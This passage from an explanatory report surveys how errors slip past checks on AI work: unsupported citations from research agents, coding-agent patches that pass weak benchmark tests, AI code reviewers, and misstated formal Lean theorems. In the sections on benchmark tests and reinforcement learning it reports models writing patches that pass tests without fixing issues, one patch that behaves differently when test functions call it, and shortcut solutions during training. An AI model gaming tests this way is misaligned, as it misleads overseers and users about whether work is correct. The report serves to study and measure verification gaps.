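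The three open models often failed to produce a cited report. Every figure in the second column is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests each model answered about 30 of the study's 130 questions. If so, Pixtral Large's scores come from only five reports.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% with a limit of two tool calls (such as searches) to 16.7% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so a developer who monitored only the first two levels would not have noticed the decline. The team attributes it to models confusing facts from different pages when they read many of them.

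Models also make errors when they see too little of each page. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, gave a small model either 400 or 1,500 characters of each source. The longer excerpts raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 58% with sources the system had found itself, and from 37% to 58% with sources human experts had cited on the same topic. The expert-cited sources therefore gave no advantage with the longer excerpts.

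A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it, because the evidence is sometimes elsewhere in the material the model read. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models answered clinical questions and attached word-for-word quotes as evidence. The share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1% when a second model could add evidence from the sections Opus had read. Such a citation is still faulty, because readers can't confirm the claim from the evidence they were given.

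### Why verifiers disagree

Whether a source supports a claim is often a matter of judgement, because the claim may be slightly broader than the source, leave out a condition or combine two passages. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of graduate students independently labelled 50 sentences from a research agent with one of five types of error or "no issues". Their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper's automatic method matched the final human labels 76% of the time.

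Some model judges are too lenient when they check citations, and others are too strict. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that experts and a model agreed 69% of the time on whether citations fully supported a claim, and that the model was usually more lenient when they disagreed. The eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested rejected at least about 86% of even the subtlest planted errors, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the good citations.

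That kind of strictness could change the results in *Cited but Not Verified*. Suppose its judge caught 90% of unsupported citations and wrongly rejected 20% of good ones. The true share of supported citations would then be about 54% for GPT-5.4, rather than the measured 47.7%, and about 95% for Claude Opus 4.5, rather than 76.8%. The first two levels would still miss at least 86% of GPT-5.4's errors. Opus 4.5 would have so few real errors that we could not tell from the published figures what share of them the first two levels missed.

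A second model's judgment doesn't settle whether a source supports a claim, because models can share errors. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.4's judgments of 160 claims with human labels. The two models' agreement with each other was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, but each model's agreement with the human labels was only about 0.47. Smaller specialized verifiers were even less reliable. One ranked a supported claim above an unsupported one 90% of the time on short factual answers, but only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, on one set of long answers.

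Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five verifiers on the same outputs from research agents. The most lenient found about 3% of citations unsupported, and the strictest up to 18%. The team also tested the verifiers on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled:

| Verifier | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
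| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

The verifiers also flag different citations. Goo and colleagues' figures imply that AttrScore flagged 13 of 300 citations and DeBERTa flagged 53, but only nine citations were flagged by both.

This makes published error rates hard to compare. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports a rate of one in nine for Google's AI Overviews. Some of the gap may come from better systems or easier questions, but the choice of verifier alone could produce a gap this large.

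### Choosing how many errors to catch

Much of the disagreement comes from where each verifier draws the line. AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, so Goo and colleagues kept AttrScore, the cheapest, and set a new threshold using human labels. Their method, called split conformal calibration, has four steps:

1. Collect n citations that people have labelled as unsupported.
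2. Have the verifier score each one from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support the claim, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the share of unsupported citations to catch. Multiply it by n + 1, round up to a whole number k, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, k is 90. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among their scores. Ninety of those positions are at or below the threshold, so the method flags the citation with a probability of at least 90%. The n + 1 correction matters for small samples. With 25 labelled citations, a threshold set to catch 90% of the sample caught 85% of new errors, while the corrected threshold caught 92%.

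A poor verifier gives the same guarantee as an accurate one but flags more good citations. The guarantee requires the new errors to resemble the labelled ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. It is also an average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that catches fewer errors than guaranteed.

Goo and colleagues set their threshold for flagging citations with questions about research papers, using other passages from the same paper as sources that didn't support the claim. When set to catch 90% of such sources, the threshold caught 90% in new examples of the same kind. On real outputs, the threshold flagged 3.3% of citations from the research agent OpenScholar and 6.1% from another agent, PaperQA2. Those outputs had no human labels, so it is unknown how many of the flagged citations were good.

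The guarantee failed on harder errors. The same threshold caught only 37% of claims paired with on-topic passages that contradicted them, as in the Taylor series example. AttrScore gave these passages an average score of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the original unsupported ones. A new threshold based on the harder errors restored the 90% catch rate but flagged about 46% of the agents' citations.

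Suppose 10 of 100 citations are unsupported, all in this harder way. At PaperQA2's flag rate, the original threshold flags about six citations, including about four of the errors. The new threshold flags 46, including nine of the errors, so a human reviewer also has to check 37 of the 90 good citations, a false alarm rate of 41%. Goo and colleagues expect errors in practice to fall between the easy and hard kinds.

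They therefore recommend resetting the threshold for each system, using at least 200 of its flagged citations that people have labelled. But labelling only flagged citations would undermine the guarantee. Flagged citations all score at or below the old threshold, so the sample would leave out the errors that escaped, and the new threshold could never be higher. A random sample avoids this but takes more work. If 10% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 unsupported ones means labelling about 2,000 citations.

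## Code that passes its tests

Code has an advantage over citations because a computer can run it and observe what it does. But a test covers only particular inputs, and a program can handle those correctly and still fail on others.

Coding agents are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code. When an agent fixes a fault, it produces a *patch*, a set of changes to existing code. A patch can face four checks, in this order:

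1. It parses, meaning that the changed files follow the grammar of the programming language.
2. It type-checks, meaning that no part of the code receives a kind of value it can't handle, such as a number where it needs text.
3. It passes the project's existing tests, so the features they cover still work on the inputs they try.
4. It passes new tests for the reported fault, so the fault no longer occurs on the inputs they try.

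OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how a widely used benchmark applies the last two. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. Human developers had already resolved each issue and included tests with their fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Others pass on both and check features that should not change. The agent receives the issue and the old code but not the tests. If its patch passes both sets, the benchmark counts the issue as solved.

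SWE-bench has no separate type check, so some simple errors get through. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a patch for SymPy, an algebra library, that tries to catch a "SympifyError" without defining the name. Python looks up the name only if an error occurs at that point, so tests can run without revealing the mistake, which a type checker would have reported.

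The third check is also incomplete because the benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on 877 patches that the benchmark had accepted from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

The word "Verified" refers mainly to screening for unclear issues and for tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 candidate tasks for these problems. They did not systematically rate whether the tests would accept wrong solutions, although they could mention it in a comment.

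### Passwords that are not text

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django can start the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database, and the issue was a request to have Django supply the password through an environment variable, a named setting that one program passes to another. Environment variables can hold only text, so the human-written fix first converts the password to text in case a user has entered it as a number in Django's settings.

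Twenty-five patches by AI agents leave out this conversion. They parse, and a type checker would report no errors because Django's code doesn't declare the password's type. They also pass the benchmark's tests, which try only text passwords such as "secret". But if the password is the number 12345, Python raises an error and the database program never starts. All 25 patches would fail a test with a numeric password.

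### Coverage and planted faults

SWE-ABS looks for such gaps in two stages. In the first, a language model writes extra tests from the issue, the human fix and the existing tests. It loosens any test that depends on incidental details of the human fix, such as the wording of an error message, and keeps only tests that the human fix passes. A program then identifies the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model writes more tests to cover any of these lines that no test has run.

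Running a line doesn't check that it works for every input, as the password tests show. In the second stage, the model therefore writes altered versions of the human fix that look plausible and pass the original tests but contain a subtle mistake. Three language models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the human fix. If a faulty version passes all the tests written so far, the model adds one that the version fails. If a harmless version fails a test, the model loosens that test.

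The extra tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks before either refinement. Covering the missed lines raised this to 198, and planting faults raised it to 251. Increasing coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, exposed few of these errors, even though developers often judge a set of tests by its coverage.

Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. When Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on these patches, 2,184 of them (19.78%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

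Two of the researchers classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They found 47 with faulty logic and 35 that fixed the main case but missed others. Only seven had a type mismatch like the one in the password example. The rest mishandled values at the edge of a range or had other faults.

### Residual error rates and catch rates

Wang and colleagues compared each agent's patch with the human fix. Their method, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that one patch passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 accepted patches, or 29.6%. A difference is not always an error, because the issue may allow either behaviour. The team examined 77 of these patches and judged 22 certainly wrong, four correct and 51 uncertain.

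They estimate that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong. This includes only the patches that were certainly wrong, scaled up to all 260 patches, and those that failed the projects' other tests but didn't show up in PatchDiff. If all the uncertain patches were wrong too, the same arithmetic would give about 31%.

One of the certain errors involves a check in SymPy that rejects points in a plane if their coordinates are imaginary. In a mode that postpones calculation, the check wrongly rejected ordinary points too. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, which fixed the reported issue but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

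Such estimates depend heavily on how thoroughly the researchers check. Of the same 11,041 patches, SWE-ABS rejected 2,184, while UTBoost, an earlier tool for adding tests, rejected only 105.

All these figures are residual error rates. Calculating a catch rate also requires the number of wrong patches that the tests rejected. The published scores allow a rough estimate, on the assumption that every patch that failed the original tests was wrong:

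| Agents | Failed the tests | Passed but judged wrong | Residual error rate | Implied catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, Wang and colleagues | 623 | about 96 | 11% | 87% |
| Thirty agents, Yu and colleagues | 3,959 | 2,184 | 20% | 64% |
| The top-scoring agent of the thirty | 106 | 83 | 21% | 56% |

The first row differs from the others partly because SWE-ABS applies a stricter standard of correctness. The second and third rows use the same standard, and the benchmark's tests caught a smaller share of the top agent's errors than of the whole group's. This fits the general pattern that catch rates fall as models improve. If the tests also rejected some correct patches, the true catch rates are lower than those in the table.

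Outside benchmarks, people usually haven't written tests for a new bug yet, so an AI model may write them. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) reports that 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed AI-written tests, but 21.8% of those patches failed the human developers' tests. The figure was 33.0% for GPT-4o, an older model.

Testing code on many random inputs can still miss errors. KernelBench, a benchmark that asks models to write fast routines for graphics processors, compares each routine's output with that of a reference program on random inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that the inputs varied too little and that the benchmark overstated the share of correct routines by 31 percentage points. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the property someone chose to prove.

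### What maintainers would merge

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches to merge, and they care about more than test results. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

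The researchers also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged. An adjusted acceptance rate of 50% corresponds to an unadjusted rate of 34%.

Dividing by 0.68 gives the share of good patches only if the maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the true share is lower.

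The maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they would not merge. Some patches failed to solve the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were not designed to measure style, so only the functional faults in the first group count as undetected errors. The mix of reasons also varied by model, with GPT-5's patches having markedly more problems with code quality than those of the Anthropic models.

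The figure of one half therefore describes how much work remains before a project can use a patch, and it can't be compared with the 11% and 20% above. Some of the remaining work may be easy. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it.

### AI reviewers

Few companies can afford to have experienced maintainers read every AI-written patch closely, so some ask a second AI model to review it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how well this works on 90 Django patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The SWE-ABS tests, with some corrections by the team, classed 55 of the patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

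Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 produced 810 reviews. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. The reviewers could read the issue and the code, run commands and write their own tests. They had no access to the internet, the human fix or the strengthened tests.

The residual error rates in the table assume that 16.7% of patches are wrong before review, the share of passing Django patches that SWE-ABS rejects.

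| Reviewer | Effort | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Residual error rate | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 33% | 6% | 12.5% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 53% | 6% | 9.1% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 55% | 6% | 8.8% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 35% | 6% | 12.2% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 40% | 9% | 11.6% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 51% | 9% | 9.7% | 4.7 cents |
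| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 22% | 6% | 14.3% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 36% | 20% | 13.8% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 49% | 11% | 10.3% | 0.8 cents |

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. If 167 of 1,000 patches that pass their tests are wrong, the best setting, Opus at high effort, accepts 76 of the wrong patches and 785 of the 833 correct ones. The review roughly halves the error rate, from 16.7% of all the patches to 8.8% of the accepted ones. About a third of the 139 patches it rejects are correct.

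More effort caught more errors, but for Opus nearly all the gain came between low and medium. The false alarm rates were measured on only 35 correct patches, so the difference between 6% and 9% is one patch.

Adding another reviewer from the same model family helps less than expected from its overall catch rate. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches. Haiku at high effort caught 49% of all the wrong patches but only five (19%) of the 26 that Opus missed.

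Reviewers catch a larger share of incorrect repairs when tests would also catch some of them. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports that training raised one reviewer's catch rate on incorrect repairs from 73.0% to 87.4%. That rate is a poor guide to how well the reviewer catches errors that remain after testing, which are probably harder to spot.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the Claude reviewer described the relevant defect in its written feedback. The reviewer may have underestimated the defect's importance or decided that the issue didn't require the missing behaviour.

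### Tests that ask for too much

The second explanation raises a serious objection to these error rates. SWE-ABS derives its tests from the human fix, so a test may require behavior that is part of the fix but was never requested in the issue. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found and repaired this fault in 53. Without those 53 tasks, the tests would have rejected about 15% of passing patches instead of 20%.

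Shen and colleagues found more such cases. They started with 60 Django patches that SWE-ABS had rejected and, after rechecking them, reclassified eight as correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then classified the behaviour missing from each of the other 52 patches as required by the issue in six cases, not required in 32 and unclear in 14. The other three patches in the final group of 55 had passed the strengthened tests, but the team found inputs that these patches handled wrongly.

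If the 32 patches are really correct, the reviewers' results also change. Opus at high effort then catches 15 of 23 wrong patches (65%) but rejects 17 of 67 correct ones (25%).

However, a patch can do everything the issue asks and still be wrong. The SymPy issue didn't ask the library to keep rejecting imaginary coordinates, but a patch that stops it from doing so still damages a working feature. The password example is less clear. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and developers might disagree about whether the conversion is essential. The classification also came from a single language model, and nobody checked it by hand. The 19.78% figure therefore probably overstates the share of faulty patches, but the objection doesn't bring that share close to zero.

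The benchmarks' original tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the issue description in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of the human developers' fix. One set of tests for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions. A working solution that gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For one SymPy task, the developers fixed three issues together, but the agent sees the description of only one.

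Correct patches can fail these tests, so the tests are not hard constraints. The 138 tasks are an unusually bad sample, since faulty tests are one reason a model keeps failing a task. But even if the other 362 tasks have no such flaws, about 16% of the benchmark is affected. The maintainers in the March study found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They looked at failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue, although the researchers had not chosen the sample at random.

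Some models pass the overly strict tests because they remember the published fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not, and recalled which version of Django had introduced it. A pass on such a task is better evidence of what was in a model's training data than of its skill. Remembering the real fix did not seem to make Opus a better reviewer. It accepted 71% of wrong patches when it relied on that memory, compared with 46% otherwise, although the patches it judged from memory may have been harder to judge.

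OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Overly strict tests were one common fault, but in 9.4% of all tasks the engineers judged the main problem to be tests that cover too little.

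The benchmark's maintainers have since repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and asked a model to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. The model succeeded on 23 of the tasks.

### Training against tests

Developers also use tests to train coding models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, receives a reward when its patch passes, and becomes more likely to produce similar patches. If the tests accept wrong patches, training might teach the model to write more of them.

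Capable models can find gaps in tests when asked to. Rajan showed models an issue, its tests and part of the human fix, and asked for patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. One patch detected when the benchmark's test functions were calling the code and behaved differently when they were.

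Training data also contains wrong patches. Rajan examined 873 passing solutions from the data used to train one open coding agent, and language models judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. The figure was 5.4% for a second data set and 2.3% for a third. For the first two sets, a patch counted as wrong only if it mishandled a case that the issue describes, which is a narrower rule than the one SWE-ABS used.

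Random errors in the reward did little harm in Hou's experiment. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reversed test results at random, but did not model persistent errors, such as a weak test that accepts the same wrong program every time.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 short programming exercises. Zhang rewarded one copy for passing the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing a stronger set of about 105 per exercise. Zhang repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

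The share of programs rewarded by the weak tests that failed the stronger tests did not grow during training. On new exercises, the copy trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead of the copy trained with the weak ones, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong answer, so training with the weak tests seems to have left old errors in place without adding new ones. Two other small models gave similar results, though in one of them the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests declined.

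In a larger experiment with real software projects and a nine-billion-parameter model, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. For 26.1% of the untrained model's passing patches, they found an input on which the patch broke existing behaviour, confirming that it was wrong. They then added tests that caught about a quarter of these wrong patches and trained the model again, but its scores on new tasks did not change detectably.

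The stronger tests lowered the rewards during training by 13 percentage points on the tasks that had them. But when the team applied the same tests to patches from the model trained without them, the rewards fell by about as much. The extra tests had made the scores more accurate without noticeably changing the model's patches.

Tests that reject correct patches did more harm. The team found at least one such test in 55% of the tasks they judged. Removing or repairing these tasks raised the trained model's scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro.

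Other researchers are more worried about wrong patches that pass. *PreciseCoder* (2026) blames rewards based only on tests for two problems seen throughout training: patches that fit the tests too closely and changes to code that already worked. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that training widens the gap between passing the tests and doing what the user wants, because a stronger model finds more ways to exploit the tests. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, reports that the model solved 28.57% of tasks across three versions of SWE-bench through shortcuts. After the team filtered out poor training tasks and monitored the model's behaviour, this fell to 0.56%, while the share of tasks solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

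These results measure something different from the two controlled experiments, so they don't contradict them. The Qwen Team's shortcuts include looking up the published fix, and a copied fix may be correct. The controlled experiments counted ordinary mistakes that passed the tests, and showed no sign that training made such mistakes more common. But those experiments used small models and short training runs, and such models may be too weak to discover the tricks that Sonnet 5.5 found when asked.

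## Machine-checked proofs of the wrong statement

Unlike a set of tests, a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. In a *formal proof*, a computer has normally checked every step, down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Mathematicians write such proofs with programs called proof assistants, of which Lean is the most popular.

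Machine-checked proofs used to be slow to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved, and nobody has to read the proof to trust the result. This is a much stronger guarantee than any set of tests or any reviewing model can give. But someone still has to read the statement, because Lean can't determine whether it expresses what its author meant.

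### What the kernel checks

A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the system's creator, gives an example. A number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some natural number k, so a proof that 3 is odd has to supply k. The kernel accepts a proof with k = 1 and rejects one with k = 2.

According to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, Lean's kernel has only a couple of thousand lines of code. An AI model can search for a proof by any method, however unreliable, because the kernel checks the finished proof. Users also need to know what the proof assumes, since Lean lets an author declare a fact as an axiom without proving it. A standard command lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

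In a machine-checked proof, the formal statement is the specification. The kernel is almost perfectly reliable at checking whether a proof establishes that statement, so nearly all undetected errors are differences between the formal statement and the intended one.

The lecture notes illustrate this with the claim that every prime above 2 is odd. A correct formal version has two hypotheses, that p is prime and that p is greater than 2, and concludes that p is odd. The faulty version replaces the second hypothesis with p = 4:

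1. The proof substitutes 4 for p, so the first hypothesis now states that 4 is prime.
2. Lean calculates that 4 is not prime, which contradicts the hypothesis.
3. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the conclusion that p is odd.

The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because no number satisfies both hypotheses and so none can be a counterexample. For the same reason, the theorem is *vacuous*. It gives no information about any prime, and the same argument would also prove that p equals a million.

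Other mistakes make a statement false. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well formed, but it has no valid proof, and anyone who tries to prove it will probably discover the mistake.

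A failed proof attempt can reveal that a formal statement is too strong, but a successful proof doesn't reveal that the statement is too weak or vacuous, because such statements are easier to prove than the intended theorem.

### A suspiciously easy lemma

A mistake of this second sort occurred in a project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results. The theorem describes how common primes are. In January 2026 the project needed an inequality. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, drafted a formal version of the written statement, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, soon proved that version.

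A contributor then pointed out that the statement was wrong, as the mathematician Terence Tao recounts in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026). In several places it used division of natural numbers, which drops the remainder, so 3/2 equals 1 and the term n^(3/2) had become n^1. For n = 100, that is 100 instead of 1,000. Tao had not reviewed the draft carefully enough, because it type-checked and looked right. He approved a corrected statement, which removed the old proof, and asked for a new proof.

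Tao suggests that a person writing the proof might have noticed that it was too easy, whereas an AI tool might not. He also expected the mistake to surface eventually even if nobody had spotted it. Later proofs in the project rely on the intended inequality, and the kernel would have rejected them if the lemma they cited stated a different one. No later proof relies on the final theorem, so people need to read its statement, and the definitions it uses, more carefully than those of the earlier lemmas.

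### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for misstatements in five sets of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Each problem pairs a statement in ordinary language with a formal one, and the prover has to prove the formal one. These are some of the faults they describe:

| Intended problem | Fault in the formal statement | Result |
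|---|---|---|
| Prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds | It leaves out the second part | Easier than the original |
| Show that the midpoints between 997 points include at least 1,991 different points | It lets the points coincide | False, since 997 copies of one point have only one midpoint |
| Find the day t, from 1 to 6, on which t² − 12t + 180 equals 160 | It uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0 | False, since the expression equals 180 on all six days |
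| Prove a property of a repeating sequence whose shortest period is N | It counts 0 as a period while ruling out every period below N | Vacuous |

Several of these faults come from Lean's conventions. Lean gives every function a value for every input, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. On natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and in Lean's main library, 2/0 and the square root of −1 are both 0. So a formula in Lean can look exactly like one in a textbook but mean something different.

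Sometimes the original problem is wrong and no translation can repair it. One benchmark gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The source had swapped x and u. Swapping them back gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16.

The team wrote programs that search formal statements for such hazards without trying to prove the theorem. When one finds a subtraction a − b on natural numbers, it tries to prove from the statement's hypotheses that b is no larger than a, and flags the subtraction if it fails. In the third example above, it would need to prove that 12t is at most t², which is false on all six days. Another program looks for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. A third tries to derive a contradiction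 from the hypotheses, because contradictory hypotheses would make the theorem vacuous.

The programs produced 4,833 findings in 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems. For 398 findings, they also produced a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample. More than half of these, 208, came from ProverBench, where the programs found 199 facts declared as axioms, which a prover can cite instead of proving anything.

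These counts don't measure the share of statements that are faulty. Many of the 13 versions contain the same problems, one statement can trigger several findings, and some findings are false alarms. When the team labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand, 42 were real faults. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, has 141 certified findings in 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of its statements have a certified fault. The full share could be much higher, because these programs can't detect most missing hypotheses or dropped questions. The share also depends on the version. Six versions of miniF2F, a set of about 488 school and olympiad problems, each have between 0 and 13 certified findings.

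The team asked language models to find mismatches in meaning between the formal and informal statements of 92 problems, checking each for six types of error. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Its accuracy of 54.6% implies a false alarm rate of about 50%. The problems came from collections of known errors. Newer models may do better.

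Faulty statements can make provers' scores too low or too high. The team corrected 20 statements that their programs had shown to be faulty, and tested two provers on both versions. The originals were unprovable, so neither prover had solved any of them. After the corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Weak statements raise scores, and the provers' scores fell on a version of the ProofNet benchmark in which people had repaired such statements. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so their effects could cancel out and leave the total score unchanged.

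A prover can also reveal that a statement is too weak. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was trivial, and until then nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős intended.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

Research results need the same scrutiny as benchmark problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results in one day. An internal model had written 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

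Some Lean code proved less than the manuscript it accompanied. The Xena Project counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, in full, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who knew only that a manuscript came with a Lean proof could easily assume so.

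OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had been formalized. Formalizing the proofs in full would have exposed the error, because the kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

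The withdrawals are still weak evidence that the formalized manuscripts are more reliable. All three stem from a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the error would probably have occurred in that group by chance alone. The way the kernel works is better evidence.

People still have to compare the formal statements with the intended ones. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the two matched. A month later the Xena Project reported that nobody had made this comparison systematically for many of the manuscripts, though it saw no reason to expect failures.

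The amount of reading needed to check a formal statement varies enormously. In one of OpenAI's strongest results, the model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked.

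The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups, is at the other extreme. The company Axiom has formalized it, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because a mistake in defining one of these groups would usually leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that accidentally admitted extra groups could weaken the theorem without preventing the proof.

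### The written argument

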